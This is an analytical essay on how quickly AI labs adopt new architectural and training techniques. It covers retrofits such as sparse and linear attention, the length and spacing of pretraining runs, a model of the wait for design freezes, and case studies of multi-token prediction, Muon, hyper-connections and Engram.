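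Researchers retrained Llama 2 7B to use a smaller key-value cache, using 6 billion tokens, or 0.3 percent of the 2 trillion in its original training. Cutting the cache by 81 percent lowered the model's average score on six short tests by 0.6 points, and cutting it by 88 percent lowered the score by 1.3. A 135-million-parameter model lost 2.4 and 3.3 points from the same cuts. Larger models may tolerate compression better, although the small model already used grouped-query attention, which shrinks the cache, so it had less redundancy to remove.

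Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary that the model updates at each token. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square, but the summary can't hold every detail, so developers usually build hybrids in which some layers keep full attention.

The GLM-5 team tested several hybrids on an older model, GLM-9B. Half of the layers kept full attention, and the others used either linear attention or windowed attention, in which a token can draw only on the 4,096 tokens nearest to it. The scores below are for RULER at 128,000 tokens. The team didn't report scores for the linear versions before further training.

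| Version of GLM-9B | Before further training | After 190 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original, full attention | 75.3 | (not retrained) |
| Windowed attention in every second layer | 6.5 | 44.9 |
| Windowed attention in layers chosen by a search | 54.0 | 69.6 |
| Linear attention with added components | not reported | 64.0 |
| Linear attention reusing more of the old weights | not reported | 67.0 |

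The choice of layers mattered more than the retraining. Windows in well-chosen layers did better with no further training than windows in every second layer did after 190 billion tokens of training. Reusing more of the old weights also helped, as it had with grouped-query attention. The last version scored 4.5 points higher than the original on a test of learning from examples in the prompt, but 7.3 points lower on a test of finding code in a long text.

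Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Jet-Nemotron* that only a few layers need full attention. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, two attention layers were critical for a general knowledge test, and two or three for retrieving information. The team froze the large blocks of weights between the attention layers and searched for the best replacements for the attention. Their two-billion-parameter model generated text 47 times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a 64,000-token context and scored higher on a harder knowledge test. But they didn't convert Qwen3, so this comparison doesn't show how the conversion affected accuracy.

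Gu and colleagues also suggest using retrofits as experiments that take little compute, since a design that fails in a converted model is unlikely to succeed in full pretraining. A lab could use these experiments to choose the architecture for its next run, even if it never releases a converted model.

Newer methods automate the choice of layers. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes training a linear replacement for every attention layer, then attaching an adjustable gate that mixes the old and new versions. The layers whose gates give the most weight to full attention keep it, and the rest become linear. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) aims to find the layers that give the best results after the recovery training.

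These conversions can take a lot of training. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) points out that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used 150 billion tokens to convert an 8-billion-parameter model, almost as many as the 160 billion that a well-known rule recommends for pretraining a model of that size. In practice, developers train small models on far more tokens. Hugging Face planned 11 trillion for SmolLM3, of which 150 billion is about 1.4 percent.

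*Ring 2.5 1T*, which has a trillion parameters, is among the largest models converted to linear attention. Its developers replaced grouped-query attention with a mixture of one latent attention layer to seven linear ones. besthub.dev's *Ling‑2.5‑1T*, a secondary source, reports that a closely related model received 9 trillion tokens of continued pretraining, more than half the number the K2 Team used to pretrain its flagship from scratch. The extra training was also meant to broaden the model's knowledge, so not all of those tokens can be attributed to the conversion. But a retrofit with that much training saves much less time and money over a new run than a smaller one would.

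### Training schedules without a fixed end

How easily a lab can train a model further depends partly on how it originally set the learning rate. Many runs lower the rate to near zero by a planned final step. To continue training after that step, the lab must either keep the rate very low, so that the model learns slowly, or raise it again, which can damage what the model has already learned.

Some learning rate schedules have no fixed end. The models that Komatsuzaki and colleagues upcycled had trained with a learning rate proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of steps so far. Extending such a run from 1 million steps to 1.5 million gradually lowers the rate by another 18 percent, so the team could resume the schedule where the original run had left off.

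A lab can also hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only near the end. DeepSeek held it constant for most of V4-Flash's training. A lab that does this can save a copy of the model before the final stage, finish one version for release, and later continue training the saved copy with new data or a modified architecture. Marin's team similarly trained the last part of its 32-billion-parameter run twice.

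Researchers also use saved copies to compare architectures. The experiments in *Native Position Reindexing for Sparse Attention* (2026) started from a copy of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, saved during its first stage of pretraining. The researchers made one version with full attention and four with sparse attention, and trained each on about 100 billion tokens in two stages. They carried over only the weights and began a new learning-rate schedule at each stage.

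DeepSeek continued training V3.2 at a low learning rate, about 1/37 of the main rate it later used for V4-Flash. This was enough because the indexer already selected most of what dense attention had used, so the other weights needed little adjustment. A larger redesign would probably need a higher rate, with more risk of damaging what the model had already learned.

Open-ended schedules make it easier to keep training a model, but they don't make its old weights fit a new architecture.

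### What retrofits leave for the next run

The GLM-5 team added only sparse attention by retrofit and made its other changes in a new pretraining run. In that run, it trained a model with twice as many parameters as its predecessor, GLM-4.5, as well as fewer layers, more experts per layer and a different form of attention. It also changed how it used the Muon optimizer.

DeepSeek did much the same over two generations. It called V3.2-Exp "an intermediate step toward our next-generation architecture", then pretrained *DeepSeek-V4* from scratch on more than 32 trillion tokens. V4-Flash used dense attention for its first trillion tokens, then switched to sparse attention after a short warm-up of the indexer. The V3.2-Exp retrofit gave users sparse attention months before V4 and let DeepSeek test the switch before building it into a much larger run.

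A trained model's size is harder to change. Komatsuzaki and colleagues enlarged a model by duplicating its layers, which helped, but less than adding experts did. They didn't try to widen it because earlier researchers had found widening less effective. OpenAI widened layers in OpenAI Five, but that network had only 159 million parameters. No one appears to have published a retrofit that changed a near-frontier model's width, tokenizer and arrangement of experts all at once.

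Most retrofits also make a model cheaper to run rather than cheaper to pretrain. Upcycling is an exception because it makes further pretraining more productive. Retrofits therefore weaken the first premise mainly for changes to attention, and much less for techniques that make pretraining more efficient.

DeepSeek and Zhipu rely on retrofits for leading models. Zhipu reported that GLM-5 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on average across eight benchmarks, so a retrofitted model can come close to the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose too little to show whether they also retrofit their current models. A news report on V3.2-Exp, *DeepSeek tests “sparse attention” to slash AI processing costs*, said it was not known how much Western companies used sparse attention. If these companies do retrofit their models, a new architecture doesn't prove that a model came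 from a new pretraining run, so outsiders have a harder time telling how often those runs begin.

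## How long pretraining runs last and how far apart they start

The second premise is that labs seldom start major pretraining runs. Run length alone can't establish this, because a lab whose runs take three months could fit four into a year. If it starts only one, something other than run length is limiting it.

### How long runs last

Epoch AI keeps a list of training times for notable models. Six of the language models on it used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations:

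| Model | Developer | Published | Operations | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |

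All six runs took between 89 and 104 days, which fits the usual outside estimate of three to four months. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 in slightly less time, so xAI must have used more or faster chips. Some of the figures are rough. For example, OpenAI didn't publish how long GPT-4's run took, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* traces an estimate of 90 to 100 days to leaked data.

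In a separate analysis of 38 frontier language models, Epoch AI found that training times had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Most of that growth seems to have come early. GPT-3 took 15 days to train in 2020, DeepMind's Gopher 38 in 2021 and Google's PaLM 64 in 2022. If training times had kept growing at that rate after GPT-4, Grok 3's run would have taken about 180 days, twice as long as it did.

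Few figures are available for the newest flagship models, but several developers of open models have published their own. Arcee AI pretrained a 400-billion-parameter model in 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to the company's *Trinity Large*. It had budgeted for just over 30 days on these machines and designed the model to fit that limit. Its technology chief told VentureBeat that the run would probably have taken two or three months on the previous generation of chips, and that newer models would have overtaken Arcee's by then.

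Smaller models don't necessarily take less time to train, because run length depends at least as much on how many chips a developer can gather as on model size. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that took about 47 days, including mid-training and context extension, and another nine for post-training. The developers used only half of their 1,024 chips for the first nine and a half days. LG's EXAONE 4.0, which is the same size, took 133 days by Epoch AI's count. The team behind Apertus, an open Swiss model, pretrained a 70-billion-parameter version and then an 8-billion one between March and early August 2025 (*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, 2026).

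### The longest run worth doing

A lab could get more out of the same chips by training for longer. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when this stops being worthwhile. In their simplest case, a lab must finish a model by a set date T and has a fixed budget. It buys its chips on the day it starts, S, and chips improve at a continuous rate g. The total training it can do by the deadline is proportional to

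E(S) = e^(gS) × (T − S)

The first factor is the quality of the chips at the start and the second is the time left to use them. The derivative with respect to S is e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1], which is zero when

T − S = 1/g

The best run therefore lasts 1/g. Waiting one more day to start loses a day of training but makes each remaining day more productive. With L days left, the gain equals gL days of training, so waiting helps as long as gL is greater than 1. The same reasoning applies to training methods if the lab must choose them at the start.

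If everything fixed at the start of a run improves threefold a year, g is ln 3, or 1.10 a year, and the best length is 0.91 years, or about 11 months. The table compares runs of other lengths that end on the same date. Efficiency is 1 for a lab that buys its chips and settles its methods on that date.

| Run length | Efficiency fixed at the start | Total training (efficiency × years) |
|---|---|---|
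| 3 months | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| 6 months | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 11 months | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 18 months | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 24 months | 0.11 | 0.22 |

A lab loses little if its run is a few months longer or shorter than the best length. But a three-month run, typical at the frontier, reaches only 57 percent of the maximum.

Sevilla and colleagues calculated the limit for several combinations of inputs. They treated software progress as continuous and took its rate from older data on image models. They thought that rate might be too low for language models.

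| What improves while the lab waits | Combined rate per year | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and software | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, software and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

Epoch AI later updated the second case, estimating that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much compute per dollar each year. The combined rate is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, which gives a limit of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Epoch AI projected that frontier runs would reach this limit around May 2027 if their length kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year. That date looks too early if the largest runs have stayed at about three months since 2023.

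Readers of the original analysis objected that a lab can save a run, upgrade its chips or methods, and resume. Sevilla and colleagues had partly allowed for this in the case of chips. If a lab can spend new money on chips that join a run in progress, it has no reason to wait for a bigger budget, and the limit for chips and budgets goes back up from 9.1 months to 3.6 years. An addition in May 2026 gives a limit of 10.2 months when budgets, chips and software all improve but only the software is fixed at the start.

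Upgrading methods during a run also raises the limit on its length. Let b be the rate of improvement in methods that a lab can adopt during a run, and g the rate of improvement in everything it must fix at the start. The best run length is then ln(1 + b/g)/b. With Epoch AI's updated figures, the limit is 8.6 months if no new methods can enter midway, about 11 if half of algorithmic progress can, and about 17 if all of it can. The limit doesn't rise further because upgrades make the later part of a run more valuable than the early part, so a lab gives up less by starting late. The longest run in Epoch AI's list was OpenAI Five's, at 296 days. OpenAI used surgery to keep altering this Dota 2 player during training.

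Labs don't seem to choose run lengths by this kind of calculation. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a student project that Epoch AI researchers mentored in 2023, examined 95 past runs. The average run used a chip design that was two and a half years old. Longer runs didn't use worse chips than shorter ones, though they would have if labs were trading time against quality. People associated with EleutherAI, an open research group, told the students that progress was too hard to predict to plan around. They also said that OpenAI had lengthened GPT-4's training run by changing chips partway through.

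The 1/g rule also leaves out what a lab does with its chips before and after the run. A lab that can use them to serve customers or run experiments loses much less by training for three months on a large cluster than the table suggests. A lab that rents its chips has even more reason to train briefly on many of them. During a long run, a competitor may also release a better model. Commenting later on the student project, Epoch AI accepts that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the disadvantage of releasing late, but it still expects a limit of roughly a year to hold.

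### What sets the interval

If runs take about three months, labs could start them much more often than they appear to. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and didn't release its next flagship pretrained from scratch, V4, until 2026. In between, it only retrofitted V3 and trained it further. V4.1-Flash, a smaller model also pretrained from scratch, followed V4 the same year. Arcee AI trained four models, the first of them small, in six months for $20 million in total. So labs can train small models in quick succession even when flagships are far apart.

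Compute is probably the main constraint on flagship models. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ operations, nearly 50 times GPT-4's, would have occupied about half of them for three months. He called that "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed the chips to serve users and run experiments. He also calculated that capacity would have to grow tenfold each year to release a model with a hundred times as much compute every two years. Releasing one every three years would require about fivefold annual growth, which he considered ambitious but perhaps feasible.

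New data centers give labs a reason to wait before starting their next run. The capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so a lab that waits a year may be able to train at a site more than three times as large. OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, in what Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026) describes as the company's largest training run. Bigger sites also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, although this estimate applies more to a lab's total stock of chips than to the size of a single run.

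New chip designs matter less to the timing of runs, since labs evidently don't wait for a new one before each run. Epoch AI found that, since Nvidia's V100, the typical design has trained frontier models for 3.9 years after its release. The same analysis found that 95 percent of the gaps between successive frontier runs on one chip design were no longer than about seven months. But those runs came from many different labs, so the figure doesn't measure the time between any one lab's runs.

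Chinese labs provide more direct evidence of how a compute shortage affects schedules. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to stretch to a year or longer if it loses access to computing power overseas. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for Chinese companies' large-scale use of advanced American chips in foreign data centers. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Moonshot's estimate is a forecast about releases rather than design freezes. Still, if Moonshot expects losing chips to at least double the time between releases, chips probably limit its schedule now.

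Zhipu AI, also known as Z.AI, has had similar trouble. It planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. The Business Times attributes the delay partly to American labs' measures against distillation (training a model on a more capable model's answers). The new chip rule could push the launch into 2027. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, probably GLM-5's base, so a count of releases would not show that the next base model was late. Using less familiar chips can also slow development. iFlytek, another Chinese developer, estimated that using domestic chips added about three months, according to the South China Morning Post.

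Small-scale trials also take time between runs. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast in 2025 that a lab wants to be sure it has the right algorithms before it commits to a large run. Transformer offers Grok 4 as a possible example of what happens otherwise. xAI pretrained it with more compute than any earlier model, but it wasn't clearly better than smaller rivals, and some observers suspected xAI had spent too little on improving its methods. Arcee AI had even less room for error, since it couldn't afford what it called "infinite retries".

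Failures can also lengthen a run. While Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, the system failed unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025). Restarting from a saved copy limits the damage from a broken chip, but a flaw in the training itself can come back. When V4's loss jumped, DeepSeek tried going back to earlier copies, but the jumps recurred, and *DeepSeek-V4* calls this approach inadequate in the long term. *BootSeer* (2025) describes industrial teams restarting the same stretch of training several times to find a fault. The Apertus team, whose whole campaign lasted about eight months, advises including time for such problems in the plan. A lab that has scheduled its next run right after the current one has left no time for them.

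Finally, labs have had cheaper ways to improve their models. According to Transformer, training models to reason gave gains comparable to those of larger pretraining runs for a small fraction of the cost, at least for a time. That lowered the return on starting a new run and may have lengthened the interval between runs in 2024 and 2025. Reasoning training has since become much more expensive, so labs probably have less reason to wait.

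### The case for a new base model every few months

The causes so far mostly apply to models that are bigger than the last. A lab might also pretrain a new base model of similar ability that costs less to run. After the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, AI governance researcher Aaron Scher argued that labs ought to train such a model every two to six months because it should pay for itself so quickly.

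Scher started from the falling cost of running a model at a given level of ability. It drops about tenfold a year by one estimate and threefold by a more cautious one. Training a new model close to the frontier costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while the leading developers spend billions a year on serving their models. The worked example is hypothetical:

1. OpenAI spends $6 billion a year on serving models, and GPT-5 accounts for half of that. Serving GPT-5 then costs $250 million a month.
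2. A new base model is smaller and handles its stored keys and values more efficiently, so it costs 40 percent less to serve. The monthly cost falls to $150 million.
3. OpenAI saves $100 million a month. If developing the new model costs less than $100 million on top of what the company would have spent anyway, it pays for itself even if another model replaces it after one month.

A 40 percent saving takes a little under three months to build up if costs fall tenfold a year, and five and a half months if they fall threefold. That accounts for most of Scher's range. Development cost affects the result fairly little, because each additional $100 million lengthens the payback time by only one month. At this rate of saving, a new model would have to cost $1.2 billion to take a year to pay off.

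Scher had low confidence in the argument, and the replies give several reasons to expect longer intervals. One is that some of the savings don't require a new base model. Estimates of falling costs track the cost of reaching a certain benchmark score, and much of the improvement in scores comes from post-training, which a lab can improve on a smaller, existing base model. Another part of the savings came from replacing eight-chip servers with much larger units that run big models more efficiently, which a lab can do without changing the model. DeepSeek cut its price by more than half after adding sparse attention, which suggests that retrofitting an existing model can also save a great deal. Only the remaining savings are a reason to train a new base model, and they could be well below 40 percent.

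A lab that replaces its base model also has to redo the post-training, which consists of many adjustments to one particular set of weights. Some of the resulting abilities may get worse on the new base model, and staff must find and fix each problem. The more compute a lab spends on post-training, the more it has to repeat. One participant in the discussion guessed that post-training accounted for over 60 percent of GPT-5.1's training compute. If that is close to right, replacing a base model costs far more than the pretraining run alone.

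The base model in use was also selected partly because it turned out well, after many trials and perhaps some less successful runs. A new model trained with better methods may still be worse than a good one from nine months ago, though it would probably beat one from eighteen months ago. Each extra run also divides the attention of the people who know how to do pretraining, who may be scarcer than the chips.

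Several participants thought that, because of these costs, the leading labs tend to produce a new series of base models about once a year. That seems more plausible than every two months, but the participants were outsiders and none had figures from a lab. Scher's argument is stronger for small and medium-sized models, which cost less to train and often serve many users. A lab could therefore replace those two or three times a year while keeping its largest base model in use longer, and a new architecture would reach the cheaper models first.

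### How outsiders recognize a new base model

Because the leading labs rarely say which releases share a base model, outsiders look for indirect signs. Each of them can mislead:

| Sign | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New tokenizer | A new base model | Labs often reuse a tokenizer, so an unchanged one proves little |
| More recent knowledge | New training data | Continued pretraining can add it to an old base model |
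| Different glitch tokens | Different training data | Continued pretraining may change them too |
| Lower price or higher speed | A smaller or redesigned model | New servers, quantization or a retrofit can have the same effect |
| Similar favorite words | A shared ancestor | Similar post-training data can make unrelated models sound alike |
| An announcement of a "new architecture" | A new base model | A retrofit also changes the architecture |

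Glitch tokens are entries in a model's vocabulary that almost never appeared in its training data, so the model responds to them strangely, for instance by misreading them. Two models with the same tokenizer but different training data have different glitch tokens, so these are more informative than the tokenizer alone. A different kind of experiment, by a participant in the discussion of Scher's argument, tentatively suggested that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 descended from GPT-4o's base model with some data added, and that GPT-5.2 was something different. A Microsoft blog post likewise described the GPT-5.2 series as built on a new architecture.

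Fine-tuning offers another way to test whether two models share a base model. A model fine-tuned on seemingly meaningless text from another model can pick up that model's traits, but this works mainly when the two share a base. Outsiders can run this test only where a lab lets them fine-tune its models.

Leaks and analysts' reports fill some of the gaps. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, concluded that OpenAI's reasoning models and the GPT-5 series still used base models from the GPT-4o era, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*. OpenAI never confirmed this. The participant's informal experiment supports the conclusion for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 but conflicts with it for GPT-5.2, if SemiAnalysis meant to include that model. Whether OpenAI's pretraining runs in that period started one year or nearly two years apart depends on details such as which base model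 GPT-5.2 used.

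## How much of the adoption lag is waiting for the next run

If a lab freezes a flagship design about once a year, a technique that misses a freeze by a day waits about a year for the next one. Most techniques will wait less. The third premise is that waiting typically makes up a substantial part of the adoption lag. Whether that is true depends as much on how long the rest of the adoption process takes as on how far apart the runs are.

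### The four parts of the lag

The adoption lag consists of four periods:

- V, proof at scale: the time from first publication or internal discovery until the lab has tested the technique well enough to trust it in a major run.
- W, waiting time: the time from then until the next design freeze.
- R, run length: the time pretraining takes, assuming it starts at the freeze.
- P, post-training and release: everything after pretraining until users get the model.

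The whole lag is V + W + R + P. The numbers in the next few calculations are illustrations, not measurements.

Suppose V is 4 months, R is 3, P is 3, and the lab freezes a design every T = 12 months. If techniques become ready at random times, every wait between 0 and 12 months is equally likely, so the average wait is T/2, or 6 months. The average lag is then 16 months, of which 6 are spent waiting. A technique that is ready just before a freeze takes 10 months, and one that just misses a freeze takes 22.

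| Months between freezes (T) | Average wait (W) | Average lag | Waiting as a share of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 17% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 29% |
| 12 | 6 | 16 | 38% |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 50% |

With ten months of other delays, waiting for the next run reaches half of the total lag only when freezes are 20 months apart. Going from one run a year to three would shorten the lag by 4 months. Halving V and P would shorten it by 3.5 months without any extra runs.

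Some labs probably freeze parts of a design well before training starts, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-4.5. A three-month gap between the freeze and the start of training adds three months to every technique's lag, however often the lab trains. The four-part split leaves out this gap, so the totals above may be too low.

### Uneven schedules and several labs

Real schedules are uneven, which makes the average wait longer. More techniques become ready during a long gap than during a short one, and those techniques wait longer on average.

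A technique that becomes ready at a random time falls into a gap of length Tᵢ with probability Tᵢ/ΣT, where ΣT is the total length of all the gaps. It then waits Tᵢ/2 on average. Adding this up over all the gaps gives

average W = ΣTᵢ² / (2ΣTᵢ) = E[T²] / (2E[T])

where E[ ] means the average over the gaps. Take a lab with gaps of 3, 3 and 18 months. The average gap is 8 months, and a lab that froze a design every 8 months would have an average wait of 4. For the uneven schedule, the average is (9 + 9 + 324)/48 = 7.1 months. Three-quarters of techniques become ready during the 18-month gap and wait 9 months on average, while the rest wait 1.5.

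An extra run therefore helps most when it splits a long gap. One more freeze in the middle of the 18-month gap would cut the average wait from 7.1 months to 3.8. A freeze in the middle of a 3-month gap would make almost no difference.

A published technique can also enter whichever lab's run comes first. Suppose n labs each freeze a design every T months, on independent schedules. The probability that no lab freezes a design within t months of the technique becoming ready is (1 − t/T)ⁿ. Integrating this from t = 0 to t = T gives the average time until the first freeze, T/(n + 1). With T = 12, that is 4 months for two labs, 3 for three and 2 for five. The average wait at any particular lab is still 6 months, and the last of five labs freezes its design after 10 months on average.

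These figures apply only to techniques that all the labs know about and trust. If a lab keeps a discovery secret, the technique has to wait for that lab's next opening. The figures also assume that the labs' schedules are independent, which they may not be, because labs buy the same generations of chips and react to one another's releases. If all five labs froze their designs on the same day, the average time until the first opening would go back up to 6 months.

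The best-documented case histories will usually show shorter waits than a typical lab experiences, because they tend to involve the first large model to use a technique, and the first adopter is often the lab whose freeze happened to come soonest.

### Problems with the assumptions

Researchers inside a lab know roughly when the next freeze is and can plan for it, so techniques don't really become ready at random times. Suppose that half of the techniques at a lab with yearly freezes become ready in the last two months before a freeze, and the rest at random in the ten months before that. The late half waits 1 month on average and the early half waits 7, so the overall average falls from 6 months to 4.

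Part of that saving is not real. A team with ten months until the next freeze has little reason to finish early, so it may spend some of the wait on extra testing, which counts as V. More frequent freezes might therefore shorten V as well as W.

A lab can also delay a run until a particular technique is ready, so techniques that are ready earlier have to wait for it. Suppose a new design depends on three techniques, each of which becomes ready at a random time within the same year. On average, the first is ready after 3 months, the second after 6 and the third after 9, when the lab freezes the design. The waits are then 6, 3 and 0 months, for an average of 3. Spare computing power wouldn't shorten these waits unless the lab was willing to start a run with an incomplete design.

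The most serious problem is that proof at scale may require a large run. In the illustration with yearly freezes, the first lab to use a technique releases its model after 16 months. A second lab that trusts only full-scale evidence can't decide to adopt the technique until that release. Its next freeze comes 6 months later, and training and release take another 6, so its lag is 28 months. Twelve of those months are spent waiting for a freeze, 6 at each lab, but someone looking only at the second lab would count the first 16 months as proof and only 6 as waiting.

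### Multi-token prediction

Without published freeze dates, outsiders have to estimate the four parts from papers, release dates and whatever the lab discloses about its training run.

In April 2024, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, most of them at Meta, presented multi-token prediction in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*. Their 13-billion-parameter model solved 12 percent more problems on the programming test HumanEval than a comparable ordinary model, and the method became more useful as models grew. This evidence was promising, but it came from models much smaller than DeepSeek-V3, the first well-known large model to use the idea, which had 671 billion parameters.

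DeepSeek modified the method by predicting the extra tokens in sequence, so that each prediction could build on the one before. Gloeckle and colleagues had predicted them in parallel, using separate output components. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that DeepSeek mainly wanted to improve training rather than speed up generation.

DeepSeek (2026) dates V3's release to December 26, 2024, eight months after the original paper. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 57 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, so the company must have frozen the design by about the end of October. V and W together therefore took at most six months. DeepSeek had to adapt and test the method in that time, so the wait was probably no longer than four months and may have been close to zero.

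Other developers followed quickly. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next as model families that adopted DeepSeek's version, all in 2025. These teams could rely on V3 as proof that it worked. DeepSeek kept the method unchanged in its own next flagship, *DeepSeek-V4*, on the grounds that V3 had validated it.

### Muon

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced the Muon optimizer in a blog post in December 2024, at least five weeks after DeepSeek must have frozen V3's design. DeepSeek therefore had to wait almost a full cycle, until its next base model, to get the main benefit.

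Muon arrived at a better time for Moonshot AI, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models. In February 2025 Moonshot published Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model trained with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot had to make two changes to scale the optimizer up: adding weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and adjusting the size of the updates to different weights. In July 2025, only seven months after the blog post, it released Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

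A three-month run and a month or more of post-training and release work would account for most of the five months between Moonlight and K2. Moonshot can't have waited long after publishing Moonlight to freeze K2's design, and may even have frozen it before then.

Whether Muon was "proven" at this point depended on the lab. Muon works on a whole matrix at a time, which is awkward when a lab has split that matrix across many chips. The chips must either exchange their pieces or repeat one another's calculations. In April 2025, *Dion* examined how Muon would have performed in the training run for Llama 3 405B. An earlier estimate had put the extra computation at 0.5 percent, but it assumed that the chips never duplicated work, and existing software couldn't avoid that duplication. *Dion* concluded that Muon's calculations would slow down training at that size.

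Three months later K2 came out with more than twice as many parameters. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to luck. K2 was a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its matrices were small. Moonshot had divided layers and experts among its chips in a way that also spread out Muon's work. The training software of the time also happened to store the numbers in a way that was convenient for Muon, but later versions didn't. A lab with a large dense model or different software couldn't take K2 as proof that Muon would work for it.

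Researchers were still testing Muon on new designs in July 2026. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared it with AdamW on a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model and a 72-billion-parameter one. Muon did as well or better, and its advantage grew with the batch size. But some weights in the Nvidia design trained better with AdamW, and developers would have to discover this by trial. These tests used up to about 5 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/400 of what GPT-4's training took.

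DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its first flagship trained with Muon, on April 24, 2026, more than 16 months after the blog post. It hasn't disclosed how long the run took. If pretraining took three months, and post-training and release took one to three, DeepSeek froze the design between late October and late December 2025. The wait was then eight to ten months if DeepSeek found Moonlight sufficient proof, or three to five if it needed to see K2. Part of that time may belong in V instead, because DeepSeek changed Muon's central calculation and wrote its own software to distribute the work.

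The simple formula gives a similar figure. V3 and V4 came out 16 months apart, and if the freezes were equally far apart, the average wait would be 8 months.

### Hyper-connections

V4's parallel streams of information took longer to arrive, for a different reason. In a standard model, each token has a single stream, a list of numbers to which each layer adds its result. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, September 2024) proposed replacing this stream with several parallel ones and letting the model learn how to mix them. The team, at ByteDance, found significant gains in language-model pretraining.

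Two obstacles stood in the way of using this in a large model. One was memory traffic. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) calculate in *mHC* that, unless better software reduces the traffic, a chip moves about 11 times as many numbers in and out of memory at each layer connection with four streams as with one. ByteDance worked on this problem too. In March 2025, *Frac-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the existing stream into parts instead of adding more streams, which kept some of the benefit and used less memory. They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model with up to 3 trillion tokens.

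The other obstacle was instability. When Xie's team at DeepSeek trained a 27-billion-parameter model with the original method, the loss suddenly rose at around step 12,000. Every layer mixes the streams again, so small increases multiply. If each of 60 successive mixing steps enlarged a signal by 14 percent, the signal would become about 2,600 times as large. In its model, the team measured worst-case amplification of about 3,000 times.

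They couldn't just remove the mixing between streams, because it produced most of the improvement. In preliminary tests, hyper-connections lowered the loss by 0.027, and mixing alone accounted for 0.022 of that. Instead, they required all the mixing weights to be zero or positive and each row and column of the mixing matrix to sum to 1. Suppose two streams carry the values 10 and 0, and each keeps 80 percent of its own value and takes 20 percent of the other's. The streams then carry 8 and 2, which still add up to 10, and the total stays the same however many layers repeat this. With four streams and better software, the method added 6.7 percent to training time.

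V4's preview came almost 19 months after the original paper. With the same assumptions about the run as before, V and W together took 13 to 15 of those months. Most of this was probably V, because the original method became unstable in a model far smaller than V4. An additional DeepSeek run in mid-2025 could have used Muon, but it might have been too early for stable hyper-connections.

The *mHC* paper appeared in December 2025, less than four months before V4. It already mentions large-scale training inside DeepSeek, so the company had probably frozen V4's design by then. But DeepSeek may have had mHC working for months before the freeze, and the paper doesn't give the date when it first worked.

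### More recent cases

Engram is a memory module that looks up information about short token sequences in a large table, so that the model doesn't have to compute it. DeepSeek described Engram in January 2026, probably after freezing V4's design, and the V4 report mentions it only as future work. Engram then appeared in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, released on September 10, 2026, where it accounts for 196 billion parameters.

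The eight months between Engram's publication and that release leave perhaps two to four months for V and W. DeepSeek spent some of this time removing a component from the module because its benefit didn't justify the extra complexity. Engram went into a smaller model that came out less than five months after V4's preview. The wait would have been longer if the next available run had been for another flagship.

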